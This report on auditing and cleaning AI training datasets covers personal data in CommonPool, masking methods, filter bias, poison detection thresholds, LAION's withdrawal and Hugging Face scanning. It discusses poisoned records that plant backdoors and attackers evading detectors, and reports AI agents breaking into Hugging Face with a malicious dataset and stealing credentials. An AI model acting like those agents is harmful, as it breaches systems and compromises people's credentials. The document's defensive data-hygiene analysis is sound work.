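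For résumés, they ran text recognition on the pictures and searched the results for terms such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter":

| Step | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Text contains a search term and the picture downloads | 3,634 |
| Legible résumé or cover letter, not obviously fake | 805 |
| Matches a real person online | 168 |

A match required a public profile or news article that shared the name and at least three other details, such as job title, city and graduation year.

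The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so 168 confirmed résumés suggest about 168,000 in total. A count like this varies from sample to sample by about its square root, here 13, and the 95% range is

168 ± 1.96 × 13 ≈ 143 to 193

or 143,000 to 193,000 for the whole dataset. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Hong and colleagues rounded the range outwards to 142,000–194,000, which is where the widely quoted "at least 142,000" comes from. The revised version gives 136,000 to 200,000. The data had not changed, but the researchers now allowed for making several estimates at once, which raises the chance that at least one range is wrong. Replacing 1.96 with 2.39, the usual value for three estimates, reproduces the new range.

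The range accounts only for sampling error. The true number of résumés is probably much higher, because the 805 legible ones alone would scale up to 805,000, and many of those may belong to real people with no public profile. A caption search also found about 14,000 more records that the team did not have time to check. However, 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so the number of people is smaller than the number of images.

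Of the 168 résumés, 112 included a physical address, and at least 11 of those were home addresses. Some listed a passport or driving licence number, a disability, or a criminal record. Others exposed information about people besides the applicant, such as referees and the applicant's children.

For faces, the team ran Rekognition on 100,000 random records. In 1,445 of them, it found a face where SCRFD had found none. People then checked these pictures and found real faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234. Scaling up gives

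854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million pictures

The first version of the paper gives a range of 102 million to 117 million, and the revised version gives 100 million to 119 million. These figures count pictures, not faces, and are minimums because they leave out faces that both detectors missed and about 1,500 pictures in the sample where SCRFD found some faces but Rekognition found more. This probably explains much of the gap between 109 million and the 194 million estimated from the maintainers' own test.

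Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 pictures had a name in the picture or caption, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. At these rates, the full dataset would contain about 6.7 million unblurred pictures with names and 6.1 million showing children under 13.

### Larger figures in the press

Guo (2025) gave much higher totals in the MIT Technology Review article *A major AI training data set contains millions of examples of personal data*. Guo wrote that the dataset probably included millions of images of passports, credit cards, birth certificates and other documents with personal information, and put the total number of images with personal information, including faces, in the hundreds of millions.

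Hong and colleagues found bank cards with names and security codes, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, but they describe examples and give no total. A total of two million would require about 2,000 confirmed documents in the sample, and the largest count of documents they published is 805 résumés. "Hundreds of millions" is plausible if it covers every picture with a recognisable face, blurred or not, but it is not an estimate from the paper either.

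### Which faces a detector misses

Face size affects detection partly because the maintainers shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before looking for faces, to save computing. A face 20 pixels wide in a picture 512 pixels wide would shrink to about 9 pixels. Running the detector on the 512-pixel version would probably find more of these small faces, but it would require processing about five times as many pixels.

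Hong and colleagues compared 400 pictures in which SCRFD had found a face with 400 in which it had missed one. The missed faces covered less than a third of the area on average. They were also darker, with an average brightness of 98 compared with 120. This could mean that the detector misses more people with dark skin, as earlier studies of other detectors have found, but poor lighting would also make faces darker, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

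The maintainers had tested for this kind of bias on FairFace, a set of face photographs labeled by race, gender and age, and SCRFD found the central face in every picture. However, *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a model to sort the faces in several well-known datasets, including FairFace, on a ten-step scale of skin tone, and found few faces in the darker half of the scale in any of them. A perfect score on FairFace is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works for people with the darkest skin. It also provides little evidence about small faces at the edge of a crowd.

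Neither team reports misses by pose, although faces in profile are generally harder to detect. A maintainer could fill these gaps by labeling the faces in a random sample of their own pictures by size, pose and skin tone, then reporting the miss rate for each group.

Using both detectors would have caught the 854 pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 0.6% of pictures with faces (9.5% of 6.3%). The real figure is probably higher, because a tiny face in a dark picture is hard for any detector to find.

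### Reading documents

Text recognition was much less reliable on web pictures than it usually is on scanned pages. Hong and colleagues typed out the legible text in 100 random pictures and tested four free programs against it. The best, PaddleOCR, found 68.4% of the words, while Tesseract, an older program, found 17.7%.

This is often good enough to find a résumé, because a single word such as "curriculum" can reveal it. A bank card is harder. Its number usually appears as four groups of four digits, and a checksum test needs all of them. If the program read each group correctly 68.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole number right only

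0.684⁴ ≈ 22%

of the time. A sharp photograph of a card should do better than this, and a creased or tilted one worse.

The team then ran Presidio, the Microsoft tool discussed earlier, on the captions and the recognised text. It flagged names in the text of 3.3 million pictures and government identity numbers in 2,800, but many of the flags were wrong. It often flagged random strings of letters and digits as account numbers, so people had to check the results.

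A document classifier could detect résumés without reading their text, but most of the pictures it flagged could be false alarms because résumés are so rare. The 805 résumés amount to about one picture in 16,000. A classifier that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other pictures would find about 725 résumés and raise about 12,800 false alarms, a precision of about 5%. Running it only on pictures whose text mentions a résumé would remove most of those errors. The remaining errors would include templates with invented names, which are designed to look like real résumés.

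### Captions and metadata

Blurring a face does little to protect someone's privacy if the caption names them. In the sample, Hong and colleagues confirmed 142 records whose text linked a full name to a sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Faces appeared in 139 of the pictures, but SCRFD had marked faces in only 119, so default blurring would have missed the faces in 20 pictures and left the names in all 142 records. Some of these people were celebrities, but one was a high school student whom a news site had interviewed about a queer event. Another record showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition, which no face detector or document classifier would have addressed.

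Cameras and editing programs also store *Exif* tags in picture files, and these tags can include the time, the place and the owner's name. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location tag. The team examined 5,000 of them and found exact coordinates in 28.6%, which suggests that about 29,000 pictures in the sample and 29 million in the full dataset contain exact coordinates. About 6% of the pictures with exact coordinates also had someone's full name in the tags.

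Metadata tags are the easiest leak to fix, because a maintainer can delete them all without deciding which ones are sensitive. A picture may need rotating first, since one tag records its orientation. CommonPool's download program, however, extracts the tags and saves them with each picture.

### What blurring costs

For models that match pictures with captions, blurring costs very little. The CommonPool maintainers trained models on the same pictures with and without it, using two ways of selecting the data:

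| Data selection | ImageNet accuracy, unblurred | ImageNet accuracy, blurred | Average over all tests, unblurred | Average over all tests, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching captions, English only | 20.9% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 24.3% |
| Best-matching 30% of captions | 28.7% | 28.2% | 30.1% | 29.8% |

*Privacy Blur* (2025) reports a similarly negligible loss for a model trained from scratch on 2.1 billion captioned images. The loss was more noticeable in outlining objects and mapping the surface of the human body, which both depend on fine detail. The maintainers also warn that blurring may do more damage to image generators, which have to learn what faces look like.

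The method of hiding a face also matters. *Privacy Blur* tested replacing the whole face with its average colour, which worked at least as well as ordinary blurring in the two detailed tasks. On photographs of celebrities, *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) found that pixelated faces gave the best search results, while models trained with masked faces did worst. Software can sometimes recover a face from a blurred picture, but a single flat colour leaves almost nothing to recover. A maintainer who uses a flat colour instead of blurring may therefore get more privacy without a further loss of performance.

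### Whether automated cleaning can remove everything

In the first version of their paper, Hong and colleagues listed among their contributions the argument that "no automated cleaning of web-scraped data can remove all PII". In the revised list, they claim only that current cleaning methods are not sufficient, but they keep the stronger wording in the legal analysis.

The audit tested a free detector on shrunken pictures from one dataset, so it cannot prove that no method will ever work. That claim is wrong for metadata, because deleting all the tags always works, but it is convincing in practice for faces. About 16% of the pictures in the maintainers' test had visible faces, which implies roughly two billion pictures with faces in the dataset. A detector that caught 99.9% of them would still miss about two million. Hiding every face would not be enough either, because people can sometimes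 recognise someone from their hair, clothes or surroundings. Models trained on the blurred pictures could still guess race and gender much better than chance, though missed faces may have contributed.

But the maintainers could have removed a lot more with simple text filters. Hong and colleagues note that the maintainers did not search for obvious strings such as email addresses. Presidio flagged email addresses in about 16,000 captions in the sample, which scales to about 16 million in the full dataset, and email patterns are among the more precise patterns for detecting personal information. The maintainers had already run a language model over every caption to remove toxic text, so a pattern search would have added little computation.

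Résumés would have taken more computation to find, because the search needs text recognition on every picture. A maintainer could then delete every image that matches the search terms without checking it. This would delete about 0.03% of the dataset, including all 805 legible résumés that the audit found. It would miss résumés whose keywords the program misread and those in languages the search did not cover.

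An image's source can also help identify personal information. Three image hosts supplied 134 of the 168 confirmed résumés. Two of them, belonging to Bing and Pinterest, carry so many ordinary pictures that dropping them would be a serious loss. The third, which supplied 27 résumés, belongs to SlideShare, a site for sharing presentations and documents. A dataset meant mainly for photographs could probably exclude that host.

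## Deciding what to do with flagged records and releasing the dataset

Dropping a whole image host, as a maintainer might do with SlideShare, removes personal information quickly but discards many harmless pictures too. A maintainer can also treat flagged records one at a time or limit who gets the dataset:

| Treatment | What it costs | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | Everything else in the record | Other copies, and other records about the same person |
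| Mask the span | Some readability | Indirect clues in the rest of the text |
| Replace the span with a consistent false value | Accuracy, since the text now says something untrue | The same clues, and sometimes links between records |
| Hold the record for review | Reviewers' time and a delay | The contents, but only to reviewers |
| Restrict access to the dataset | Some users, including outside auditors | Everything, to anyone approved |

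Masking and replacement suit personal information because most privacy detectors mark the exact string. A poison detector usually flags a whole record without showing which part is harmful, so the maintainer has to delete or hold it.

### Masking, replacing or deleting

SK Telecom masks an email address with a placeholder that names the type of identifier, which keeps the surrounding text usable. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who built a data-preparation library called CuratorKIT, think placeholders damage the text too much. CuratorKIT replaces "John Smith" with the same realistic false name throughout the record. A maintainer who is unsure which method is better can train a small model on each version of the data and test both models on the original text. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) does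 this with models that find names.

CuratorKIT gives a person a new false name in each record, so nobody can use the false name to connect two records. The other system uses the same false name for that person across the whole dataset. This keeps a story coherent when it spans several records, but it also lets anyone who recognises the person in one record find the others.

False values calculated from the real ones can also reveal the originals. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, replaces each email address with a code based on its hash. With a plain hash, someone who had a list of addresses could hash them all and look for matches, so the calculation should include a secret key. Publishing the hash of an original page next to its masked version creates the same problem. A US phone number has only ten digits, so a computer could try every possible number in the gap until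 the hash matched. Maintainers should publish hashes of the final text only.

Masking also makes missed identifiers easier to notice than replacing names with realistic false ones does, because any name still visible in masked text must be real. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) masked names of people, places and organisations throughout a training set, and a check of 50 documents suggested that about 13% of mentions remained. Rare names, which are usually the easiest to trace to one person, were more likely to remain.

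CuratorKIT deletes any record that contains a credential, on the grounds that the text around a masked key could still teach a model to expose keys. Deleting the record loses little in a web crawl but more in a code dataset, where the file may be useful. *CIDR* instead replaces the key and scans again. If any secret remains, it withholds the whole repository until a person investigates.

### When removing one address exposes another

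Removing some people's information can make a model repeat other people's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, using email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of company emails. They inserted each address once into Wikipedia text, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result, and gave it 25,000 short prompts. They then removed every address the model had repeated and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining data. Given the same prompts, the second model repeated addresses that the first had not.

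The new model repeated addresses that the previous one had not. New addresses stopped appearing after four rounds of removal. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining always involves some randomness, so the team also retrained five models without removing anything. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a removal.

The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity in the first model, much like the ones it had repeated. They seem to have been nearly memorised from the start, and removing the most exposed addresses caused the next ones to be exposed.

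Removing many addresses at once still greatly reduces the total number that can be extracted. The team extracted 283 addresses when they trained on all of them, but only 57 when they trained on half. Adding addresses also made those already in the data easier to extract, in one case raising the number extracted about 7.5-fold. A maintainer should therefore mask every address the detector can find, not just those that a test model repeats.

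Testing a model once is also unreliable because later training can make it output an email address that it did not output before. The team found 177 such cases. When they removed later training text that overlapped with the names in those addresses, all but 10 stopped appearing. An address missed in a public dataset might therefore appear only after a company fine-tunes the model on its customers' emails. These experiments covered only email addresses and fairly small, fine-tuned models, so the size of the effect in a large model trained from scratch is unknown.

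### Setting a threshold from the costs

Suppose a detector's score, s, is the probability that a record is a target. Write M for the cost of missing a target, A for the cost of treating a harmless record as a target, and R for the cost of having a person check. If the treatment always works and the person is always right, the expected costs are

leave the record alone: s × M

treat it: (1 − s) × A

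review it: R

Treating a record is cheaper than leaving it alone when s is above A/(A + M). Review is the cheapest choice when s is between R/M and 1 − R/A. Here are two invented examples, with costs measured in minutes of a reviewer's time:

| | Masking a phone number | Deleting a rare document |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss (M) | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of a false alarm (A) | 0.01 | 5 |
| Cost of review (R) | 1 | 1 |
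| Leave alone | Below 0.01% | Below 1% |
| Review | Never | 1% to 80% |
| Treat | Above 0.01% | Above 80% |

Masking a harmless number does so little damage that checking it first would waste time. By the same formula, leaving in phone numbers found with 22% precision makes sense only if masking a harmless number does at least 0.28 times as much damage as exposing a real phone number. That is hard to believe for ordinary prose, but more plausible for a parts catalogue.

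CuratorKIT's filter for toxic text accepts records that score below 0.1, rejects those above 0.5, and can send the rest to an LLM judge. A score of 0.1 rarely means a 10% chance that the record is toxic. A maintainer can estimate the actual rate for each range of scores by having people label a few hundred records from it.

For poison, M has no fixed value because a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned records, so the harm from missing one depends on how many others get through. The maintainer can instead decide how many poisoned records the dataset could tolerate, then choose the highest threshold that should leave fewer than that number in the dataset. Removing a clean record also does more harm when the record is in a rare dialect or on a rare topic.

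### What over-filtering removes

The best measurements of such losses come from filters for offensive or low-quality text. C4, a widely used web dataset, exists with and without a blocklist that removes any page containing certain words. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to find documents in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. Their counts give these losses:

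| Documents | Without blocklist | With blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 395 million | 365 million | 7.6% |
| African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37.2% |

The blocklist removed this dialect at about five times the average rate, but the classifier that identified the dialect was often wrong. Native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents in a sample, and some of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Still, grammatical features of the dialect became less common after filtering, and most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep mainstream English than the dialect.

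*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a blocklist of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These are not the blocklist's overall flag rates for each group. Two students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, but that figure probably exaggerates the error because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) also found that filters for harmful content reduced the representation of vulnerable groups.

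None of these filters was designed to detect poison, so the evidence is indirect. But removing outliers targets unusual writing even more directly, and some detectors remove many records. One defence in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) discards the 30% of records farthest from the average for their class. If a poison detector affected a dialect as unevenly as the C4 blocklist did, a false positive rate of 0.61% would remove about 3% of the dialect, and a rate of 7% would remove about a third.

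A maintainer can reduce the loss by comparing each record with others in the same group. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) looks for abnormal records within each subgroup and tests whether removing them makes a model more accurate and fairer on clean data. SK Telecom similarly sets a separate quality threshold for each subject, with lower thresholds for subjects where much of the knowledge is rare. Both methods need group labels, and an attacker could hide poison in a group with a low standard.

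### A worked release of ten million documents

Suppose a maintainer has 10 million English web pages, about 9.3 billion tokens, and has already removed duplicates and saved each page's address, date and number of copies. The maintainer searches for credentials first because this takes little compute and keeps live keys out of the later tools. The other detectors then run on the original text and only record what they find. Masking comes last because replacing a real name with a false one could hide a repeated phrase that would have revealed poison.

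The counts for emails, IP addresses and phone numbers below are scaled down from Subramani and colleagues' estimates for the Pile. The other rates are invented: 0.1% of pages contain something formatted like a credential, 1% contain a private person's details, and the detector for those details finds 80% of those pages and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| Target | Treatment | Flags | Real targets among them |
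|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Delete the page | 10,000 pages | Unknown |
| Email addresses | Mask | 400,000 strings | 308,000 |
| IP addresses | Mask | 190,000 strings | 108,000 |
| US phone numbers | Mask | 35,000 strings | 7,500 |
| Private details | Replace | 278,000 pages | 80,000 |
| Poison | Delete or hold | 5,175 pages | 175 |

Nobody reviews the privacy flags before treatment. Searching for private details with Privacy Filter would take about 460 hours on one graphics card and cost about $900 at the price assumed earlier.

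In the poison row's scenario, someone has planted 250 poisoned pages. At Telltale's error rates, the detector would flag about 61,000 pages, which would take one person 1,020 hours to read. The maintainer therefore raises the threshold until the detector finds 70% of the poisoned pages and flags only 0.05% of harmless ones (these rates are also invented). The detector then misses 75 poisoned pages, fewer than the 100 that failed to create the gibberish backdoor.

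Reading all 5,175 flagged pages would take 86 hours and could make the result worse. If reviewers recognised only half of the poison, they would return the rest to the dataset, leaving about 160 poisoned pages. The maintainer instead deletes most of the flagged pages unread and holds only 400 that come from rare dialects or topics. Those stay out of the release until somebody clears them.

To measure the detection rate for private details, the maintainer plants 300 pages with invented people in a copy of the dataset. They vary the format, the type of information and the origin of the names. Suppose the detector finds 240 of the 300. With a detection rate of 0.8, the 95% range is

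0.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) ≈ 75% to 85%

Planted pages test only for problems the maintainer thought of, so reviewers also read the original versions of 3,000 random unflagged pages, mixed with 300 flagged ones. Suppose they find private details in six of the unflagged pages. This suggests that the detector missed about 19,000 such pages in all, with a 95% upper bound of about 38,000. If 86 of the 300 flagged pages contain real private details, the detector correctly flagged about 80,000 pages in all. Its detection rate is then about 80%, or 68% if it missed 38,000. If the rate on planted pages was much higher than this estimate, those pages were probably too easy to detect.

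| Reading | Pages | Hours at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged sample | 3,000 | 50 |
| Flagged sample | 300 | 5 |
| Pages held for possible poison | 400 | 7 |
| Total | 3,700 | 62 |

The maintainer could also plant harmless imitations of known kinds of poison in the copy, but would learn little from the result about other kinds. Poison is too rare for the random sample to be useful here.

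The maintainer publishes these results in a *dataset card*, a document that describes the dataset to its users:

| Entry | What the card reports |
|---|---|
| Targets | Private people's details, but not company contacts or authors' names |
| Tools | Each detector's name, version and date |
| Treatment | 10,000 pages deleted for credentials, about 625,000 strings masked, details replaced in 278,000 pages |
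| Detection rate | 80% of 300 planted pages (75% to 85%), with a figure for each group of names |
| Remaining private details | About 19,000 pages, possibly as many as 38,000 |
| Poison | 5,175 pages flagged, the share of planted imitations found, and no estimate for other kinds |
| Losses | Share of each dialect and topic deleted |
| Maintenance | Version number, file hashes and a contact for removal requests |

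CuratorKIT automatically writes a card, file hashes, and a file of every rejected record and why it was rejected. That file helps the maintainer correct mistakes, but it also collects the dataset's credentials in one place, so it should stay private.

### Corrections and removal requests

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) asks maintainers to state before release who will look after a dataset, how users will hear about changes and what will happen to old versions. Without such a plan, corrections may never reach the people who use the data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for 38,422 retracted scientific papers in peS2o, a public training set, and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. In a sample of those papers, 79% had no mention of their retraction in the dataset.

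When someone asks a maintainer to remove their information, the maintainer should search for other copies of the record and other records about the same person, then release a new version. Anyone with both versions can compare them to see exactly what changed, and if only one record is missing, they can find the information the person wanted to hide. Combining removals with many ordinary deletions is safer, but urgent removals should not wait long for the next batch.

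### How LAION withdrew and reissued its dataset

The nonprofit LAION faced this problem on a much larger scale. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, which has more than 5.8 billion image links, included 1,008 confirmed links to child sexual abuse images. Fortune (2023) reported that LAION withdrew its datasets just before Thiel's report came out. In its notice, LAION (2023) said that data protection law required immediate deletion of this material, and urged users to delete or clean their copies.

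Withdrawing the links did not delete images that users had already downloaded. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, anyone who had downloaded the dataset's images, even in late 2023, probably possessed thousands of illegal ones. Telling those users was therefore urgent. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist only one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. Earlier private notice would have given LAION time to prepare the withdrawal.

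Child protection organisations gave LAION lists of hashes of known abuse images. LAION compared these with hashes of its own pictures, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against poisoning, and identified 2,236 links without anyone at LAION having to open them. LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only images on the lists, since hashes cannot find abuse images that no organisation has catalogued.

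LAION reissued the dataset in August 2024 in two versions. The less strict one also leaves out pictures that a classifier scored above 0.95 for unsafe content and whose text matched suspicious keywords. It removed about 65 million links, or roughly 29,000 for each of the 2,236 links to illegal images. The extra removals make the correction safer to distribute, because users can compare their old copy with the new version and delete whatever is missing, but someone looking for the illegal images cannot tell which of the 65 million links lead to them.

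Users must now give their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading the dataset. This restricts access only lightly, but it gives LAION a record of who has a copy, which could help LAION contact them if it finds another problem.

None of this changes models already trained on the old version. The Stanford report recommended retiring image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway had recently removed one, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face. Withdrawn datasets can also stay in use. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset, after its withdrawal. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends putting a clear warning on the old download page,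 which at least reaches people who return to it.

### What Hugging Face scans

Hugging Face hosts most open training datasets. It scans every uploaded file for malware and warns visitors if it finds any, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. The owner still has to remove a flagged file. The site also checks for harmful code in *pickle* files, a Python format that can run code when opened, according to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*. VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, adds its own analysis through a collaboration with Hugging Face (VirusTotal, 2025).

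Hugging Face uses TruffleHog to scan every upload for credentials. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* says that owners are emailed only if the key works, and that owners can turn these emails off. Owners get no email about a key that TruffleHog cannot test, though the key may still work.

An email does not help if the owner ignores it. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports that Truffle Security scanned the roughly 815,000 public datasets on Hugging Face and found 221,303 live credentials in 6,003 of them. About 44% of the credentials were in more than one dataset. One key, pasted into a chatbot conversation, had spread to 1,131 datasets. Deleting the key from one dataset would leave it in the others, so the only complete remedy is for its owner to revoke it.

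Personal information gets less attention. Hugging Face's *Experimenting with Automatic PII Detection on the Hub using Presidio* (2024) describes a trial of reports that estimate how much personal information a dataset contains. None of these scans looks for poisoned records, so a dataset without warnings could still plant a backdoor in a model trained on it.

Scanning other people's data also puts whoever runs the scanner at risk. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents broke into the company's systems in July 2026 with a malicious dataset that made the site's processing software run their code. They then stole credentials and moved to other internal systems. The company found no sign that they had altered public datasets. Maintainers who accept files from strangers should process those files on an isolated machine with no passwords or keys.

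### Whether to publish the detection rules

Subramani and colleagues published their patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, although someone could use them to collect personal information. They hope the benefit outweighs the harm, and for these patterns it probably does. Anyone who wants to harvest email addresses can easily write a pattern, and publishing the rules lets users find mistakes and screen other datasets in the same way. Publication also rarely makes the detector less effective, because most people whose details are in a crawl are not trying to get them past a filter.

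Poisoners try to evade filters. DEPA, for example, did worse against dead code tuned to get past it. Keeping the rules secret makes such tuning harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the detector works or whether it removes text in a particular dialect. Secrecy also becomes less effective with each release, because attackers can see which of their pages survived. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, its error rates and how much data it removes from each group, but share the exact thresholds and planted test pages only with other maintainers and auditors who ask.

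Publishing a list of what a detector found requires more care than publishing the detection rules. Ayrey withholds the names of the affected datasets and the locations of the keys because a reader could use that information immediately. Maintainers can send such lists privately to whoever can cancel the keys or take down the pages.
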